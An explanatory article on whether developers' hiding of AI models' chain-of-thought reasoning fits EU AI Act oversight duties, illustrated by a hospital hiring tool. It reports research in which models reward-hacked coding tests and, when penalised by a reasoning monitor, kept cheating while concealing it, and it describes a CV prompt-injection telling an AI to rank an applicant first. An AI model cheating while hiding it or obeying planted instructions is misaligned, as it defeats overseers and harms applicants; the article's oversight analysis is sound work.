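# Whether hiding AI reasoning from users is compatible with human oversight requirements

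## What does it mean to hide a model's reasoning, and from whom?

A chain of thought is the text an AI model writes while working through a problem, before it answers. Most leading models now write one, and for a hard problem it can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest developers, do not let customers of their main models read this text, and instead show a summary or only the answer. Lawmakers, especially in the European Union, have begun to require human oversight, which means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment. Whether hiding the chain of thought is compatible with this requirement depends first on what the developers hide and from whom.

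### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has just written. This matters because, as Anthropic explains in *Thinking*, its current guide for software developers, a model that answers in a single pass has to get everything right at the first attempt, without scratch work or checking. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can build on them, test them and drop an approach that fails.

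The technique began with a change to the prompt. In 2022 researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised scores on mathematics tests by as much as 340%, as the newsletter Asimov's Addendum recounts in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. Developers later trained models to write out reasoning steps without being asked. OpenAI first got convincing results from this training in mid-2023, according to *An Alien Mind* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). OpenAI's current developer documentation gives the length of the reasoning as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

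Raw reasoning is the unedited text of a model's reasoning. A reasoning summary is a shorter account, usually written by another model, that the developer shows instead. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to sort applications for a payroll job into two groups, with the stronger candidates in the first.

| What the reader gets | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Advert asks for five years in payroll, she has six. Certificate from 2019, valid five years, so it lapsed in 2024. But the advert accepts people willing to renew, so that's fine. No work listed from March 2021 to June 2022. Parental leave? Doesn't say. The others in the pile have no gaps. Second group. |
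| Reasoning summary | I compared the applicant's experience and certificate with the advertisement, then looked at her work history alongside the other applications. |
| Answer alone | Second group. Experience meets the requirement. Certificate needs renewal. |

Every statement in the summary and the answer is true, but only the raw reasoning makes clear that the point against the applicant was a fifteen-month gap. The summary refers to the gap only as "work history". The answer mentions only one drawback, the certificate, which the model had dismissed as unimportant. A recruiter who read only the answer would probably conclude that the certificate decided the outcome.

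### Withheld, unfaithful and unwritten reasoning

People use the word "hidden" for three different situations, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

In the hospital example, the reasoning is withheld from the recruiter. The text exists and mentions the gap, so the recruiter would learn about the gap if somebody handed the text over.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought states the factors that produced the answer. Suppose the model had written only about the certificate, but would have put the same applicant in the first group if her work history had shown no gap. The gap then determined her group, but the chain of thought omits it. A recruiter who read the complete text would still have the wrong explanation. Unfaithful reasoning does not require an intention to deceive. *Reasoning models don't always say what they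 think* (Anthropic, 2025) tests models for this problem.

Finally, some reasoning is unwritten, meaning that it takes place inside the model and never becomes text. This is true of every model to some extent, since each token results from a long series of calculations on numbers that no one reads. But a model's design affects how much of its reasoning happens this way. *What is neuralese?*, an online explainer, describes how a model that reasons in text turns its intermediate results into words and then reads them back in, so people, and simpler models that people trust more, can read along. A model that instead feeds its internal numbers back into itself skips that readable step.

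This possibility became a public controversy in September 2026. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that OpenAI's Astra model uses a method called "recurrent depth". The method reduces the computing power needed for each request and leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to safety researchers, Astra reasons less in visible text. Astra still produces some chain of thought. OpenAI bills customers for the reasoning tokens of the later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries of them. The dispute is therefore about how much of Astra's reasoning the text still covers.

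All of these can occur in a single system. A law requiring developers to publish raw reasoning would end the withholding, but it would not make the text faithful, and it could not reveal reasoning the model never wrote down.

### Who might read it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has names for the parties with an interest in a model's reasoning. *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on systems for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models,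 which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In the recitals of that law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators pointed to several delays, including the late arrival of technical standards. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

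In the hospital example, the model developer is the company that trained the underlying model. It can read whatever the model writes on its servers, and in the Act's terms it is also the provider of a general-purpose model. A software company has built that model into a tool for sorting applications and sells the tool under its own name, which makes the software company the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital is the deployer. The overseer is the member of the hospital's staff assigned to monitor the tool's behaviour and correct it. The end user is the recruiter who types the request and reads the result. In a small organisation, the overseer and the end user may well be the same person. The applicant is the affected person, and she may never see the tool.

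Outside evaluators and regulators, who are not part of this chain, could also read the reasoning. An outside evaluator is a research group or testing body that examines a model it did not build. Regulators include the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act's rules on AI systems, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

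Each party in the chain can pass on only what it receives. If the model developer withholds the raw reasoning from the software company, the hospital cannot get it from the software company, regardless of their contract. A software company may also receive the full text and choose to show its customers none of it. An evaluator or regulator might get the text directly from the developer even if nobody at the hospital receives it.

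The word "user" is therefore ambiguous. In debates about regulation, it often means the deployer, which here is the hospital. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "user" for what the final law calls the deployer. In debates about products, "user" normally means the end user, the person at the keyboard. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is an end user but not a deployer, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use. Software developers also use the word for businesses that send requests to a model from their own programs. So the complaint that "users cannot see the reasoning" may be about the hospital, the recruiter or the software company, and the law treats these parties differently.

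### What developers show

Commercial products began withholding reasoning in earnest on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models it had trained to reason at length before answering. Customers use such models through an app such as ChatGPT or through a developer interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests and receive responses. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), published on the day of release, reports that API customers paid for the reasoning tokens but could not see them, while ChatGPT displayed a summary. OpenAI named safety monitoring and competitive advantage among its reasons for withholding the reasoning.

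Other developers at first let users see the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed all users the entire chain of thought of its R1 model, and according to Asimov's Addendum the feature became so popular that it put pressure on Western developers. Anthropic also let people read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model of early 2025. For the Claude 4 models, its developer interface returned a summary instead. On its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it, and no setting returns the raw reasoning.

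A second model reads the raw reasoning and writes the summary, so the summary is not the reasoning model's own account of its work. At Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so the summary cannot influence the answer. OpenAI's summarizer also checks the text for harmful content and blocks it, as the company explained in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025).

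OpenAI's documentation includes a sample reasoning summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary runs to several sentences and includes the thought that a hint of the city's charm might be nice, before settling on a clear and direct reply. The answer itself is a single plain sentence. A reader cannot tell from the sample whether the summary left out any of the raw reasoning, and, as Asimov's Addendum points out, outsiders have no tools for checking a summary against the original. A summary can therefore introduce errors into an explanation, on top of any unfaithfulness in the raw reasoning.

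For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software, Anthropic also offers an option between summarizing the reasoning and showing nothing. Some of its models write short updates between steps about what they have just found and what they will do next. Customers can choose to receive these updates, which are meant for the person watching the agent, while the reasoning stays hidden. Asking the model for its reasoning is not a reliable way around this restriction, because on several recent Claude models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal, which the interface labels "reasoning_extraction".

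Encryption lets a developer withhold a model's reasoning even when the customer has to store it. When a model looks something up, say in a hospital's staff database, it pauses until the result arrives, and then needs its earlier reasoning to continue properly. If the developer does not store the conversation, the customer has to keep that reasoning and send it back. The developer therefore encrypts the reasoning before sending it to the customer as a long string of characters. The customer's software stores the string and attaches it, unchanged, to the next request, and the developer's servers decrypt it for the model.

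The customer thus holds a copy of the reasoning that it cannot read. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes expecting to find the model's reasoning in the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and finding a 600-character signature and no text. He advises readers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail. OpenAI also limits what customers can do with the encrypted reasoning. For instance, it discards the reasoning if a customer passes it to a different family of models or to another organisation. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

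Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. By default, Google's developer interface returns only the answer. It provides summaries on request and uses an encrypted "thought signature" to carry the reasoning from one step to the next. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including what customers cannot read. OpenAI and Google also report the number of reasoning tokens, so customers can see how much text they are missing.

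Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly do not hide the reasoning. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can read every token it produces, and the developers' hosted services tend to show the reasoning too. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the documentation for its V4 models, shows the chain of thought returned as readable text in a field beside the answer. In one sample, about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model writes that it must find out the date before it can request a forecast. Alibaba Cloud and Moonshot AI return the reasoning of their Qwen and Kimi models in a field of the same name, though for its flagship, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot promises only that the reasoning "may be returned". When a DeepSeek model pauses to use a tool, the customer sends the earlier reasoning back in plain text, so developers need encryption for continuity between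 steps only if they also want to keep the reasoning secret.

| Developer and models | Raw reasoning through the developer interface | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | No | On request; may require verification of the customer's organisation | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | No | On request | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | No | On request | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
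| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, though not guaranteed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

What end users see is a separate decision. OpenAI decides this for ChatGPT, where it shows a summary. A company that builds a product on another developer's model decides it for that product, but can only show what it receives. The two decisions can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's open-weight models, called gpt-oss. Whoever runs gpt-oss gets the raw reasoning, for analysis and safety research. But OpenAI tells these companies not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. If the hospital's tool ran on gpt-oss and its maker followed this advice, the maker could read about the fifteen-month gap but the recruiter could not.

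## Why do developers hide reasoning, and what do critics answer?

On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model through its reasoning as reasons for hiding the chain of thought. Monitoring bears most directly on human oversight. In OpenAI's view, the chain of thought stays useful to overseers only if the company does not have to make it presentable to users. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning mainly to protect this kind of monitoring and secondarily to prevent distillation.

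### Hiding reasoning to protect monitoring

The argument has four steps:

1. People, or other models, can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, as long as training has not shaped that text to please a reader.
2. If users see the chain of thought, the developer will want it to be polite and to follow the company's content rules.
3. The developer will achieve this by training the model on its chain of thought.
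4. After such training, the model may go on misbehaving while its chain of thought no longer mentions it.

The developer should therefore keep the text away from users, so that it has less reason to tidy it.

The first step depends on how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to high scores. If the grader looks only at results, the model has no direct incentive to leave anything out of its reasoning. Pachocki cautions that a model can have bad tendencies that it does not need to reason about in writing, and monitoring the text will not reveal those.

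In the hospital example, the raw reasoning included the words "Parental leave? Doesn't say." Recruiters who saw that line might well complain, and the developer could respond by training the model never to speculate about parental leave. That would stop the complaints, but if the model still marked down applicants with gaps in their work history, the developer's own staff would no longer see the line that could have alerted them.

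### What happened when researchers penalized the reasoning

The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. All of them, including Pachocki, worked at OpenAI.

They first tested whether reading the reasoning helps catch cheating. While being trained on programming tasks scored by automated tests, what was then OpenAI's most advanced model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. They used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor it. One version of the monitor read everything, including the chain of thought, while the other saw only the model's actions and final output. The monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, and the other caught 60%. For one of the two methods, the difference was larger, at 93% against 40%.

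The monitor with access to the reasoning detected more cheating, and its flags were only slightly less precise. Of the cases it flagged, 77% involved one of the two known cheating methods, compared with 81% for the monitor without the reasoning. Some of the remaining flags were probably correct too, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating and the researchers could count only these two methods.

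Then the researchers trained a less capable model on similar tasks, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought. This model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than one trained without that requirement. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and it stopped revealing the cheating in its chain of thought. The monitor caught almost none of its cheating, compared with nearly all of the other model's.

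Early in training, the penalty brought only benefits. The concealment appeared later, which made the result more troubling. The researchers could see the change because they had designed the tasks with a separate check for cheating. A developer training a model on ordinary work often has no such check, so it might see fewer alarms and conclude that the model had improved.

The experiment has limits. In the second part, the monitor saw the reasoning but not the actions, and Baker and colleagues say that cheating this simple could escape notice only for that reason. A more complicated scheme might be hard to carry out without reasoning about it in writing. The penalty also targeted signs of cheating directly. Training a model to sound friendlier in its reasoning is a milder intervention, and the experiment does not establish that it would have the same effect. The experiment supports the claim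 that penalizing reasoning can make it useless for monitoring. But it did not involve users reading anything, so it does not test whether showing reasoning leads developers to penalize it.

### Can a developer show reasoning without training on it?

Showing users a model's reasoning and training on that reasoning are separate decisions, and a company could do one without the other. OpenAI treated them separately in its 2024 statement. It wrote that it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies if it wanted to monitor that reasoning, and that it did not want users to see reasoning without such training. The second point is a judgement about what is fit for the public to read, and another company could judge differently.

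Pachocki's version is stronger because he describes hiding as long-term protection from training pressure. On this reading, OpenAI was guarding against its own future temptation to retrain the model in response to complaints. A company that shows raw reasoning to millions of people will get complaints about offensive or foolish lines, and each one is a reason to retrain. Companies that have shown reasoning provide some evidence about this prediction.

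Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude’s extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company left this reasoning out of its usual character training, which gives Claude its tone and manner, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever led to the answer. Anthropic warned users that the text would seem detached and would sometimes be wrong. A developer can therefore show raw reasoning without first giving it a pleasant manner. But Anthropic called the feature a research preview and switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, so the trial was too short to show whether complaints would eventually have changed the training. Anthropic also raised a much more speculative worry that models might learn in training that their thoughts would be displayed and begin to hide some of them.

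DeepSeek's R1 fits OpenAI's prediction better. An earlier version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek used it because people preferred the more readable text. When training the model to be harmless, DeepSeek scored the reasoning as well as the answer. When training it to be helpful, DeepSeek scored only the answer, to interfere less with the reasoning.

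These rewards probably differ in how much they hinder oversight. The Decoder warns in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* that training for readability or a consistent style could make reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Still, keeping to one language may help a monitor by making the reasoning readable. The harmlessness reward is closer to what OpenAI feared, because it penalizes reasoning for its content. An overseer would want the text to show when a model is considering a harmful action.

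OpenAI has itself given outsiders access to raw reasoning. According to its *gpt-oss model card* (2025), OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of these open-weight models and hoped that businesses using them would build their own monitoring. It told those businesses not to show the raw text to end users, so it could let them read everything without making the text fit for the public.

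Hiding reasoning has not reliably kept it out of training either. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, much smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

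OpenAI made a similar mistake. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker repeated the company's commitment not to directly optimize the reasoning of its leading models, and announced new measurements starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In May, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discussed OpenAI's finding that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it.

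| Model | Who could read the raw reasoning | Did training score the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Users, except for rare harmful passages | Not for character |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Users | Yes, deliberately, for language and harmlessness |
| gpt-oss | Anyone running the model; OpenAI advises against showing it unfiltered to end users | No direct pressure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Yes, by accident |
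| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | Yes, by accident |

Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give polite answers may change how it reasons. Redwood Research suspects this spillover matters more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Summaries do not remove the problem entirely. Baker and colleagues point out that if summaries influence which of two responses users choose, training on those choices puts some pressure on the underlying reasoning.

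OpenAI's own safety training makes the boundary harder to draw. When the company said it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought, it also reported that it had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them. By its account, the share of safe responses to a set of difficult harmful requests rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for o1-preview. The two claims about training are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not penalize it for thoughts that broke them. Even so, the training influenced what the reasoning contained, and Baker and colleagues mention training on examples of reasoning as one way a model might become harder to monitor.

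The argument is therefore a strong reason not to score reasoning in training. It is a moderately good reason not to show raw reasoning to the general public, whose reactions developers collect and use in large numbers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the text from a business that has to supervise a system. A hospital employee who reads the reasoning behind a few dozen applications puts little pressure on the developer to change it, and the developer can agree not to train on that employee's reactions. Businesses also complain, but gpt-oss shows that a developer can give them the raw text and tell them what to expect.

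### Preventing distillation

Developers also have a simpler, commercial reason to hide reasoning, which is to stop competitors from reproducing their results at a fraction of the cost of the original research. A chain of thought is good material for distillation because it shows how a strong model gets from a question to an answer. In 2024, Willison interpreted OpenAI's reference to "competitive advantage" as describing this motive. Guo and colleagues reported that R1's reasoning ability could be transferred to smaller models, which confirmed that the material is valuable.

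Recent evidence shows that the threat is real. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that the campaigns targeted Claude's chain of thought, among other things. It also reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives about similar activity by DeepSeek employees, and that Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

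Hiding the reasoning has given only partial protection. By the time Anthropic reported these campaigns, it had already replaced raw reasoning with summaries on its newer models, and competitors evidently still found the outputs worth collecting. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) describes research in which outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, until the companies blocked the method. Hiding reasoning can still be worthwhile if it raises competitors' costs, even though it sometimes fails.

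The more important reply is that distillation is a reason to be careful about who gets the text, and customers such as hospitals are not building competing models. Asimov's Addendum proposes graduated access, in which businesses that use AI in critical applications would get the full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough to test their methods, and regulators would be able to audit decisions in high-risk systems. A developer might object that fraudulent accounts can pose as hospitals, which is a reasonable concern given that there were 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But OpenAI may already require an organisation to verify its identity before giving it reasoning summaries. Developers could apply stricter checks to customers who want the raw text, limit how much each one receives, and forbid them by contract from using it for training.

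Such a scheme would cost money, and some text would probably leak. How far the law protects trade secrets from demands for disclosure is a separate question. But the wish to prevent distillation does not by itself justify withholding reasoning from overseers, because the developer's potential loss does not reduce their need for the information.

### Harmful and confidential content

Reasoning that a developer leaves untrained may contain things the developer would never allow in an answer. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model might set out some of the relevant facts in its reasoning before refusing, and the refusal would be worthless if the user could read that reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic had a related concern that people could study Claude's reasoning to get better at bypassing its safeguards.

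A second worry is that the reasoning may contain errors and offensive language. OpenAI warned that the reasoning of gpt-oss may include invented facts and wording that does not meet its usual policies. A participant in an online discussion of *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* suggested that developers may not want to answer for text that nobody has checked for publication, and that might lead to complaints or lawsuits even when the final answer is fine. This is speculation, but it fits OpenAI's statement that it did not want users to see unaligned reasoning.

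Anthropic's first solution, used with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was to encrypt only potentially harmful passages, on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and to tell the user that the rest of the thought process was unavailable. It expected to do this rarely. The model could still think about these subjects when that helped it write a harmless answer. A filter will miss some harmful passages, and readers can infer from a gap that the model touched on something sensitive. But in a tool that sorts job applications, few passages would concern such subjects, so a filter would leave nearly all of the reasoning readable.

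Another reason to hide reasoning is to protect confidential instructions. A company that builds a product usually gives the model written instructions that its customers do not see, and OpenAI notes that the raw reasoning may repeat them. In the hospital example, the software company might have told the model how much weight to give experience and certificates, and may want to keep that from the hospital. But this cannot justify withholding the reasoning from the software company, which wrote the instructions. It is also an awkward reason to withhold it from the hospital, whose overseer would have good grounds to ask how the tool weighs experience.

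Private information about the affected person is harder to deal with. The question about parental leave in the model's reasoning was a guess about an applicant's family life. Showing it to a recruiter could suggest something the recruiter had not considered, and storing it would put speculation about her on file. Yet the same line is the best evidence that the tool might be treating parents unfairly. One answer is to show it to the person who checks the tool but not to the recruiter who makes the choice. This does not work in a small organisation where one employee has both roles.

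### User experience

In 2024, OpenAI listed user experience as a reason for hiding reasoning but did not explain it. The argument is probably that raw reasoning is long, untidy and sometimes wrong, so most people would rather not have it. There is good evidence that raw reasoning fits this description. Anthropic expected some users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the half-formed thoughts frustrating, and the recovered reasoning that Willison quotes in 2026 consists of notes without full sentences, clearly never meant for other people to read.

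User experience is a good reason to show a summary by default, but a poor reason to refuse the full text to a customer who requests it. DeepSeek's visible reasoning was popular, and when Anthropic showed Claude's, it said that users could understand and check answers more easily and might learn to get better ones. Some Anthropic researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics recognized their own way of working in the text, with its repeated checks and changes of direction. A product can also keep the reasoning hidden until a user asks for it.

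### What critics want the reasoning for

Software developers want to see a model's reasoning so they can debug their software. On the day o1-preview was released, Willison objected that he could run a complicated prompt and have important details of how the model handled it hidden from him, which he called a big step backwards. If the hospital's tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, the software company needs to know whether the model misread the certificate, misunderstood the advertisement or followed a badly worded instruction, because each problem has a different solution. With only the answer, the company has to change one thing at a time and rerun the tool. OpenAI tried to compensate by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers. But a programmer may most need to see the idea that misled the model, and it is not obvious that the model would repeat it.

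Visible reasoning can also help people notice planted instructions. In a prompt injection attack, a third party places commands in material that the model will read. An applicant might hide white text on the white background of her CV, telling any AI system to rank her first. The recruiter sees a normal CV and a favourable result. The raw reasoning might show the model following the instruction, while a summary could describe the same step as reviewing the application. Defences have been imperfect: in early 2025, Anthropic reported blocking 88% of these attacks when Claude was operating a computer, up from 74% without the new protections. According to Willison's 2026 account, encryption can add to the risk, because the unreadable blocks of reasoning that customers store can carry planted instructions.

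Another complaint is about billing. A participant in the discussion of Claude Code objected to "not being able to read the tokens you are paying for". Customers cannot tell from the token count alone whether half of the text they paid for was the model repeating itself without making progress. This complaint matters less for oversight than the others, although an overseer would also be interested to know if a tool repeatedly got stuck on certain applications.

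Visible reasoning also helps people contest an answer. Asimov's Addendum notes that people rely on models when they advise doctors, assist lawyers or make major decisions in their own lives, and argues that they will increasingly need to examine how a model reached its conclusion. A recruiter who disagrees with the tool about an applicant can argue far more effectively with a reason like "fifteen-month gap" than with a result like "second group", and so can the applicant if someone tells her the reason.

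Some of these uses require more faithful reasoning than others. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention. Reasoning that reveals the problem only some of the time is still useful for debugging or spotting a planted instruction, but contesting a decision requires reasoning that is more faithful. If the reasoning mentions only the certificate but the gap decided the outcome, the applicant could renew her certificate and be no better off.

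Finally, critics object that only the developer can read the reasoning. When OpenAI hides reasoning to monitor it, everyone else must trust that OpenAI is monitoring it, has kept the text free from training pressure, and will report what it finds even if the findings hurt its business. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading shows in unusual detail how much trust this involves.

OpenAI had investigated whether the grading made its models harder to monitor, concluded that any effect was probably small, and shared a draft with Redwood. The draft left out crucial information, so the reviewer could not at first evaluate important claims, but OpenAI then added much of what was missing. He mostly agreed in the end, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models. He estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading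 had taught them to leave out worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power. But OpenAI kept a key figure, the total amount of training, secret for commercial reasons and gave some assurances without the supporting evidence. He wrote that a reader who assumed OpenAI was choosing its evidence to persuade should not find the case convincing at all.

Showing reasoning to users would have solved only part of this problem. The reviewer worried about patterns that might occur in one in a thousand training attempts, which a recruiter reading about individual applicants would never see. The reviewer needed internal records that only OpenAI could provide.

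## What must a human overseer be able to see under the law?

Four articles in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems determine what an overseer must be able to see. They use general words such as "interpret", "understand" and "monitor", which have to fit every kind of system, from a simple formula for credit scores to a language model that reads job applications. The rules for high-risk systems never mention a chain of thought. The Digital Omnibus changed when the four articles start to apply, but not their wording.

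| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Whoever monitors the system, including the deployer | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 13, transparency | Provider | Deployer | The deployer must be able to interpret and use the output, with the help of written instructions |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, partly through measures that the deployer carries out | The people who oversee the system | Overseers must be able to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system |
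| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Its overseers, affected people and the authorities | The deployer must appoint capable overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |

In the hospital example, the software company is the provider and owes its duties to the hospital, which must appoint and support an overseer. The recruiter benefits directly only if she is also the overseer. The four articles place no duty on the company that trained the underlying model unless it also provides the high-risk system. Any duties it has to the software company are a separate matter.

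### What the provider must explain to the deployer

*Article 13* requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A chain of thought is arguably part of that operation, so the article could cover it. But the article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which depends on what the deployer needs, and doesn't require any particular record.

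The hidden chain of thought is probably not itself an "output". The Act's definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and describes outputs as able to influence the system's surroundings. The recruiter acts on the words "Second group", and the chain of thought influences her only through that answer. If the tool displayed the reasoning, it might well become an output too, and the software company would then have to help the hospital interpret it.

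Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions for use to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system without that ability does not breach this requirement.

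A hiring tool that shows reasoning summaries has such an ability, so the software company must describe it. The instructions must be complete, correct and clear. They would probably not meet that requirement if they described the summary as the hiring model's own record of its thinking when a second model had written it.

However, the software company writes the instructions before the hospital receives any applications. The overseer can learn from them that the tool tends to mark down people with gaps in their work history, but not whether a gap put this applicant in the second group.

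### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

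The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Test results can show the hospital's overseer how often the tool misjudges certificates. Comparing results across hundreds of applications can show that people with career breaks do worse. Neither would readily explain a single strange result, such as an applicant ranked first because of white text hidden in her CV, but the chain of thought might.

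The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The law requires providers to make this awareness possible, but not to eliminate the bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and human oversight, describes a failure of this provision that it "anticipates and cannot prevent". Showing the reasoning is one of many measures a provider might try against automation bias, along with training, warnings and changes to the screen, and the law's text does not single it out.

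The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This requirement comes closest to a right to see reasoning. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which breaks the Act's requirements down into risks that providers have to address, derives two risks from this provision, that the output lacks interpretability and that the overseer lacks the skill to interpret it. A provider could therefore disclose all of the reasoning and still fall short if the overseer could not understand it.

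*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same provision into questions for companies that use language models in hiring. It asks which interpretability tools overseers receive and gives several examples. Feature importance estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a result. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have led to a different result, such as removing the gap from the application. Examples and counterexamples show how the system treats similar cases. A provider can produce all of these without giving anyone the chain of thought.

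The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A button that moves an applicant to the first group lets the overseer override the output, but the overseer also needs a reason to press it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* raises the questions of whether the system can recognize a doubtful case and decline to give a result, and how it alerts the overseer. Such an alert would help when the model is uncertain, but not when it confidently marks an applicant down for a bad reason.

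Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button. Overseers hardly need to see the reasoning to do this with a tool that sorts applications, but they may need to see a good deal of it with an agent that sends emails or changes records by itself. If they learn of the agent's plan only from its actions, they may stop it too late.

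### Logs and the deployer's own duties

*Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The article gives a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification, which is recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces. That list covers when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result, but not how the system reached the match.

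The hiring tool's log could therefore contain only the application, the result, the time and the model version. From that log, an overseer could discover after some months that parents returning to work do badly. The chain of thought could reveal the problem with the first such applicant. The article requires records "relevant for" monitoring, and reasoning text arguably qualifies, but the wording does not settle the matter.

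Encrypted reasoning adds little to a log that people are supposed to interpret if neither the hospital nor the software company can decrypt it. Under Article 13, the instructions must, where relevant, describe the mechanisms that allow deployers to collect, store and interpret the logs. A software company could still store the encrypted text and claim to have recorded the reasoning, and the text might help an investigator later if the developer agreed to decrypt it.

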